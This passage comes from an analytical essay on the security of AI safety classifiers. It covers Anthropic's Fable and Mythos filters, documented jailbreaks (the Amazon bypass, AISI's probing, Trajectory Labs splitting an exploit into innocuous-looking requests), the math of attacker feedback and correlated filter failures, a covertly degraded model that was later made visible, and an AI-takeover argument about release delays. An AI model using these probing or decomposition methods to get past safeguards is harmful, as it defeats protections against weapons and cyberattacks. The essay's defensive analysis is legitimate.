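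| July 1 | New classifier blocks the Amazon technique and more harmless coding requests |
| August 7 | Everyday health and educational questions about biology allowed |
| September 1 | Finding software vulnerabilities allowed, exploits still blocked |

The Amazon technique had mostly got Fable 5 to find vulnerabilities. Less than three months after the government restricted the model over that report, Anthropic was offering everyone the same general kind of help, though exploit code would still be blocked. This supports Anthropic's view that the June bypass was mostly harmless, but it could also reflect pressure from customers, who had complained about the filters. Anyone who had learned to get past the filter for this purpose no longer needed to do so.

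Anthropic also reported that testers had found no critical-severity jailbreak for Fable 5.1's hacking safeguards. Two outside organisations took part, and the security company Gray Swan ran automated tests. If "critical" refers to the top of the CJS scale, testers may still have found jailbreaks one level down.

Vetted access grew slowly. In September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) still described the Mythos version as limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic had only just enrolled the first participants in its biology programme. Tiered access makes a strict public filter easier to justify if legitimate experts have another way to get what they need. In the first months, most biologists had no such alternative when the filter blocked their work.

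### The November versions and OpenAI's tiers

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), published on November 9, describes the same arrangement. Everyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations working in security or biomedical research can apply for Mythos 5.2 through recently expanded verification programmes. The model behind the filters is more capable than it was in June. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a test in which teams of experts used Mythos 5.2 on a difficult project involving viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants said that without the model they could not have finished in the 16 hours allowed. However, no team's report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, so the model was far from doing all the work the project required.

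Monitoring has become less uniform. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos traffic for 30 days. But Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes a new system that keeps the data on the customer's own infrastructure and runs automated monitoring there. Until that system is ready, some vetted security customers can use Mythos 5.2 without Anthropic keeping any of their data, if they already had an agreement to that effect. These customers get the strongest hacking abilities with the fewest filters, and Anthropic has no stored record to search later, so preventing misuse depends almost entirely on the vetting.

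OpenAI has comparable tiers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported in June that OpenAI gave its unrestricted hacking models only to vetted users. Sobhan adds that the US government asked OpenAI to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. The stricter version of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI gives to risky accounts amounts to a further tier below the ordinary one.

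The boundary between tiers keeps moving because cheaper models catch up. Mythos 5.1, the restricted model of September, scored 61.7% on CyScenarioBench, a hacking benchmark. Within about two months, Opus 5.5, from Anthropic's less expensive, second-best line, scored 67.6% with its safeguards off. Mythos 5.2 scored 76.3%. Anthropic has responded by requiring security teams to apply for advanced hacking help from Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 as well. The public versions of those models now need strong filters too, which gives attackers more and cheaper places to practise if the classifiers resemble Fable's.

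## Hiding, varying, publishing or delaying the defences

A company worried about attackers practising on its public models can keep selling them and try to make the practice less useful. Anthropic tried something like this in June 2026, when it launched Fable 5 with one safeguard that was invisible to users, but it gave up the idea within two days.

### Hiding that a filter has acted

The invisible safeguard covered requests for help building frontier AI models, including help designing the computer systems that train them. Fable 5 answered these requests instead of refusing them or passing them to a weaker model, but Anthropic made the answers worse. Lambert's *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* (2026) quotes the original system card, which lists several ways of doing this, including changing the user's prompt and shifting the model's internal numbers in a chosen direction. Goldman's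 *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic expected the safeguard to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

Anthropic explained why it had chosen an invisible safeguard when it reversed that decision, in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026). "Visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust," the company wrote, and making them robust takes time. It said it could target an invisible safeguard more narrowly and release it sooner, with very few false positives.

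*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains the reasoning. If the app announces every switch to a weaker model, anyone can find out which wordings the classifier catches. To compensate, the company has to block a much wider range of requests, including many harmless ones. An invisible safeguard therefore interrupts honest users much less often.

Weakening the model without notice also slows down an attacker who can check the answers. Suppose code from the full model passes the attacker's own tests 80% of the time, and code from the weakened model passes 50% of the time. Each test result then gives about 0.3 bits of information about whether the safeguard acted, so the attacker needs more than 20 results to be 99% sure. With a visible notice, the attacker needs only one answer. An attack like AISI's, which used 660,000 verdicts on Claude, could need around 15 million answers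 without visible notices, and the attacker would have to test every one.

But Anthropic wanted to stop rival AI developers, who can run such tests better than almost anyone. According to Mowshowitz, the main targets were foreign adversaries, and terms of service and account bans do very little against them. These developers could compare Fable's answers with another model's or with their own engineers' work. Hiding a filter would probably work better against a novice who wants a weapon and can't judge the science, yet Anthropic made its biology filters visible from the start.

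Many researchers objected that they could no longer trust the answers they got. Lambert, who builds open models, called an AI that becomes less intelligent without notifying its user "categorically misaligned", and asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it did for hacking and biology. Mowshowitz accepts the security reason but still considers the policy a serious mistake. He thinks a visible filter would be less disruptive even if it affected ten times as many requests, because people who hit it would still get an answer from Opus and everyone else could stop worrying.

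The 0.03% figure does little to remove the worry, because a user who gets a poor answer still can't tell whether the safeguard caused it. If Fable gives poor answers to 5% of difficult requests for ordinary reasons, and the safeguard spoils another 0.03% at random, the safeguard causes only about one poor answer in 170. That share would be far higher for someone who builds training systems for a living.

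Some critics objected to the restriction itself, so making it visible didn't address their complaint. Goldman quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who warned that "secret sabotage" strengthened the argument that AI safety is hype to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, complained that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. This anger may also weaken security, because companies need outsiders to report jailbreaks, and people who distrust a company are probably less willing to help it.

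Secrecy also deprives the company of corrections. When a visible filter wrongly blocks something, people complain and post screenshots, but they can't report a false alarm they don't know about. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, early prototypes of the safeguard also caused repeated reasoning failures in the model, although the company had dealt with the resulting signs of distress by launch.

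Anthropic now handles these requests as visibly as those about hacking or biology. It warned that users might see more false positives, which fits its original reasoning, but it doesn't seem to have published how many more. The reversal was probably right, because secrecy offered the least protection against the well-equipped developers Anthropic had in mind and made honest users doubt answers that the safeguard hadn't affected.

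### Holding a filter in reserve

A company can also hold a whole filter in reserve by keeping it off its public products. It might use this filter only on its most dangerous system, or switch it on for everyone when a jailbreak gets past the usual one. While the filter is off the public products, attackers can't send it requests there, so they can't learn from its refusals.

The best argument for keeping a filter in reserve is that it gives the company time to repair the one attackers have beaten. Anthropic expects a repair to take 1 to 10 days, and a jailbreak can keep working until the repair is finished. The company also expects Fable 5's hacking classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. If a new reserve filter lasted as long, it could cover much of the repair time. Attackers would have spent those days practising on it, though, so the company would need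 to prepare another.

Nobody knows how strong an unused filter is, though. The company can run it silently on live traffic to measure how often it would block harmless requests. But that traffic contains no attacks developed against this particular filter, so the test provides much less information about how well the filter would resist such attacks.

Private red-teaming, in which a company gives selected testers access and asks them to break the filter, supplies some of the missing evidence. In the private part of Fable 5's pre-launch bug bounty, testers made 2,000 submissions against Fable 5 itself, and none succeeded. In the public part, people made about 100,000 attempts on Opus 4.8 with very similar safeguards. Two succeeded, each on only one of the simpler tasks.

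No successes in 2,000 attempts sounds reassuring, but it is a small sample. If each attempt independently has a chance $q$ of succeeding, the chance that all 2,000 fail is

$$(1-q)^{2000}$$

which is still about 5% when $q$ is 0.15%. The private result therefore can't confidently rule out a filter that gives way once in every 670 attempts. That would be 75 times the success rate in the public contest.

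The bounty's rules also favoured the filter. Participants couldn't use the model's API, which prevented highly automated attacks, and they couldn't go back to an earlier point in a conversation after being blocked. Anthropic cites both restrictions as reasons for caution. Its own automated attacker, which could go back and try again, completed 5% of a set of short hacking tasks on Fable 5, compared with 57% on Opus 4.8 and 73% on Opus 4.7.

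A few very good testers may be more useful than thousands of submissions. AISI's team got answers to single questions about hacking within a few hours of testing Fable 5's final safeguards. After about two more days, it could sometimes get the model through several steps of an attack, but not reliably through a long one. So a company that can get testers this good can learn within days that its reserve filter has a weakness.

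Showing that a filter is strong is much harder. The Amazon researchers got past Fable 5's filters after all of this testing. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 reported that the testing firm Trajectory Labs had spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on the new version without finding a universal jailbreak. Another firm, 10a Labs, ran over 6,700 prompts and got nothing that an attacker could turn into a weapon. Anthropic still doesn't expect its classifiers to be perfectly robust.

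A reserve filter also goes out of date while it is unused, like the classifier in *JailbreaksOverTime* that nobody retrained. The company can keep the reserve current by training it on attacks on the public filter, but then the two filters are likely to develop the same gaps.

One compromise is to run the reserve filter on stored traffic and use it to decide which accounts to investigate. Attackers would get feedback only when they lost an account, perhaps days later and without learning which request was responsible. But by then the model would already have given the dangerous answer. This approach therefore makes more sense against an attacker who needs dozens of answers over several weeks than against one who needs a single answer.

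### Varying filters between systems

A company with a consumer product and a high-stakes system can put different filters on them. How much this helps depends on how often the same attacks defeat both. If each filter fails with probability $p$, and their failures have correlation $r$, the probability that both fail is

$$P(\text{both fail}) = p^2 + r\,p(1-p)$$

When the failures are independent, $r$ is 0 and only the first term remains. When the filters always fail together, $r$ is 1 and the second filter adds nothing. If each filter misses 10% of attacks, the results are:

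| Correlation $r$ | Both filters fail | Second filter fails, given that the first has failed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 55% |
| 1 | 10% | 100% |

The middle column covers a system that uses both filters at once. The last column covers an attacker who has found a way past the consumer filter and tries the same method on the other system. At a correlation of 0.5, practice has raised that attacker's chance of success from 10% to 55%.

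When two filters are good, even a small correlation between their failures makes an attack much more likely to get past both. Two independent filters that each miss one attack in 1,000 would both miss one in a million. With a correlation of 0.1, they would both miss about one in 10,000. Multiplying two low failure rates to estimate the failure rate of the pair is therefore risky. These figures also assume a fixed collection of attacks, but an attacker who can test against both filters will look for attacks that beat both.

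Sharing a classifier is the most obvious cause of correlated failures, and sharing training data is another. Anthropic relied on both in its public bounty, where Opus 4.8 stood in for Fable 5, with the same classifier and a probe trained on the same data. If the failures had not been highly correlated, testers would have learned little about Fable from attacks on Opus. But attackers can also practise on any stand-in that is similar enough to be useful to testers.

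Filters can fail together because they enforce the same policy. Before the release of Fable 5.1, Trajectory Labs' testers got the model to do separate pieces of work that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they produced a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic's policy allowed the individual requests, so a second classifier with the same policy would probably have allowed them too, even if Anthropic had trained it differently. The damage was likely small, since Anthropic expects weaker models could have produced comparable results unaided.

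Filters from different companies may share some weaknesses because many of them are language models. *OpenAI's new safety tools* (Nolan, 2025) reports that attacks developed on open models sometimes work on private ones, and that researchers suspect this is partly due to something inherent in how all large language models encode language.

A company that wants its filters to fail on different attacks from one another should therefore vary more than the wording of the training data. It could use a different team, underlying model or kind of evidence for each filter. Batch-level monitoring is probably the most useful addition, because it can detect a suspicious series of requests that a classifier would pass one at a time.

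Changing a filter over time also helps, though perhaps less than one would hope. Before Fable 5's launch, Trajectory Labs had a technique that worked on an earlier version of the safeguards. The firm took five days to adapt it to the launch version, and then got a guarded Opus 4.8 to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. Five days of extra work is a real burden for an attacker, but a well-funded one can easily manage it.

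Varying filters requires extra training and testing, and it also leaves the company with less information about attacks. If attacks on the consumer filter rarely work on the high-stakes filter, the company's records of those attacks reveal little about the high-stakes filter's weaknesses. At a correlation of zero, public traffic would reveal nothing about them, and the high-stakes filter would be nearly as untested as a reserve. A large company can make up for this by paying for expert tests of the high-stakes filter, but a small one may be safer with a single filter that many people have tried to break.

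### Publishing filters

Security engineers have long distrusted defences that depend on secrecy. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs, who wrote about military codes, argued that a system should remain secure even if the enemy obtains its design. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to the maxim that the enemy knows the system. In *The Pitfalls of “Security by Obscurity”*, Hall and colleagues (2025) describe how the security community came to accept the principle, often against pressure from industry, and ask what people who work on AI can learn from it.

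In a code, the principle works because the system has a secret key that is separate from its design. Someone who knows everything about a modern cipher with a 128-bit key still has to find the right key among

$$2^{128} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

possibilities. If the key leaks, the owner chooses another and keeps the same design.

Hall and colleagues concede that hiding a well-built system can make it harder to attack. They object to secrecy as the main protection because it gives the owner a false sense of security. A flaw exists whether or not anyone has published it, and a malicious person may find it first. If outsiders can study the system, more people can find and report flaws, and other designers can avoid the same mistakes. Hall and colleagues favour graded disclosure, in which the developer usually hears about a flaw before the public does, over publishing everything at once.

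In one of their examples, organisations published records of people's web searches and film ratings with the names removed, and researchers then showed that they could still identify some of the people. These public demonstrations did much more than earlier warnings to make organisations careful. But nobody could take the records back, and the same would be true of a classifier's weights once published.

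A learned filter's weights are the nearest thing it has to a key, since a company can keep them private and replace them by retraining. But retraining may not make what an attacker knew about the old weights useless, as changing a key would. In Gupta and colleagues' experiments, attacks on one image classifier also worked on others with the same design but different weights. If attackers obtained a classifier's weights, the company would probably have to change the training data or the design as well as retrain.

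Hall and colleagues raise a related problem. Developers train many AI systems, including some guardrails, to do well on a proxy for what they want. If the proxy becomes public, people can aim to satisfy it without serving its purpose. They know of no good analogue in security research, where publishing a sound design doesn't in itself make it less useful. They still think openness about such proxies has important benefits, and they leave the conflict unresolved.

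The principle therefore gives good reasons to publish how a filter works in general, what policy it enforces and how often it fails, but much weaker reasons to publish the weights. The principle's warning against depending on secrecy still applies to the weights, because AISI broke two companies' classifiers without having them. A company should assume that determined attackers will eventually learn how its filter behaves by testing it.

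OpenAI published the weights of its two gpt-oss-safeguard classifiers in October 2025. They read a written policy and apply it to text, so a business can change its rules by editing a document. Older classifiers learn one fixed policy from examples, so changing it means collecting new examples and retraining. Each business can write its own policy and keep it private, which may hide some of the filter's rules from attackers who have the weights. Secrecy helps little on dangerous subjects, because anyone can guess that a filter against biological weapons forbids instructions for making them.

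Nolan asked several experts about the release. David Krueger, an AI safety professor, thought it could help attackers as well as defenders. Vasilios Mavroudis of the Alan Turing Institute accepted that it might cause some short-term pain, but argued that sharing how defences work produces defences that are hard to get round in the long term. Robert Trager of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thought determined jailbreakers would succeed anyway, so developers may as well have free tools that stop less determined people.

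Mavroudis's argument depends on how long the short term lasts. Imagine that a private filter misses 5% of attacks every year. An open one misses 10% at first, but outsiders help to improve it so quickly that the rate halves each year. After $t$ years it misses

$$10\% \times 2^{-t}$$

The open filter catches up with the private one after one year and is clearly better after two. But if attacks arrive at a steady rate, it takes about 2.3 years for the total number of successful attacks against it to fall below the private filter's total. That is a reasonable trade-off when a failure means a customer service chatbot is rude. In a high-stakes setting, one of the extra failures in the first year could do more harm than all the later improvement prevents.

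The numbers are invented. The open filter improves only if people study it and someone fixes the flaws they find, and businesses that downloaded an old copy benefit only if they install the new version. AI companies replace classifiers often (Anthropic changed Fable 5's several times in its first three months), so a particular open filter may be obsolete before opening it brings any benefit. The design lessons could still apply to its successors, which is probably the strongest version of Mavroudis's argument.

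Wide use of one free classifier could give many products the same weaknesses. In Nolan's article, the computer scientist John Thickstun warns that if the whole industry adopts OpenAI's standards, it risks institutionalising one company's view of safety. It would also risk institutionalising that company's mistakes. If hundreds of products relied on gpt-oss-safeguard, attackers could practise on their own copy and try the results on all of them.

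Open classifiers look worthwhile for ordinary moderation, where many small businesses would otherwise have weaker filters or none. For the classifiers that guard against weapons and serious cyberattacks, a better compromise is to publish the design and test results but give the weights only to selected outside testers. This loses some of the benefit of public scrutiny, but developers could not reverse a leak or a bad decision to publish the weights.

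### Delaying public release

Withholding a new model is the surest way to stop attackers practising on its filters. A delay also gives the company more time for private testing and lets defenders use the model before criminals do. Some saved jailbreaks will stop working during the delay. One with a half-life of six months has a 63% chance of still working after four months.

Delaying a model's release also keeps it from legitimate users. When people complained that Fable 5 kept passing their requests to Opus, Mowshowitz replied that the practical alternative was to have Opus all the time. If a crude filter keeps users from the new model in 5% of sessions, a four-week delay denies them as much access as 80 weeks with the filter. A wide safety margin therefore seems better than a delay for people whose work rarely triggers the filter, though a biologist, whose work may trigger it often, might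 reasonably disagree.

*Beware delaying public deployment* (2026), an essay from AI Futures, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, argues that a company shouldn't delay a model's public release unless it also slows development and its own internal use of the model, because otherwise its private models get further ahead of anything the public can study. If capability doubles every 4.3 months, as in the timing model for saved jailbreaks, a four-month delay leaves the public almost one doubling further behind.

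The essay is mainly about the risk of a takeover by an AI system with bad goals, or by a small group of people who control an AI system. The author argues that a company will use its internal model to build the next one, so the internal model largely determines the next one's goals. By the time a model that could take over is ready for public release, it may be too late to intervene. A large gap between internal and public models also leaves society less able to understand what is coming, concentrates power in the company, and keeps useful tools from outside safety researchers. The author thinks that sharing a model with selected partners, as in Project Glasswing, misses most of the benefits of a smaller gap.

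The essay's main example is Mythos. Anthropic began using the first version internally on February 24, 2026, and had not released it publicly four months later. The author tentatively believes Anthropic should have released it soon after training, because models at that level pose little risk of a global catastrophe. Fable 5 complicates the example because it gave the public most of Mythos 5's abilities in June, until the government intervened. A filtered release can therefore narrow the gap between internal and public access without unlocking the most dangerous uses.

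The author concedes that delaying the release of the first models that carry a real risk of catastrophic misuse probably reduces that risk in the short term. Over roughly one to five years the effect is less clear, because public use reveals the risks and lets more defenders prepare. The author thinks delay is likely to be harmful in the long run, but isn't sure. The author also grants that the best policy against misuse might be to keep public models well behind the frontier, so that defenders always have a large advantage. That would take a lot of discipline and money, and society would be less ready if a company later released a much stronger model all at once.

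The answer may differ between biological weapons and hacking. The essay suggests that biology probably favours attackers more than hacking does, but that refusals can reduce the biological risk with less harm to defenders. In that case, a company could release a model with strict biology filters instead of delaying it for everyone. With hacking, a strict filter or a delay also takes tools away from the people who fix software.

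The author worries most that, after a public release, other developers will use the model to speed up their own AI research. The essay suggests that safeguards against frontier AI development could reduce this effect, and cites Anthropic's attempt, the restriction it first hid from users and then made visible. If the restriction works, a company has less reason to delay a release, but the restriction now has to work against people who can see each time it stops them.

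The concession about near-term misuse matters more than the argument about takeover for the narrower question of what attackers learn from filters. A delay of weeks or months gives a company time to find the weaknesses that good private testers can find. Longer delays help less and less, because only public use would reveal most of the remaining weaknesses, and attackers can start looking for them as soon as the model comes out.
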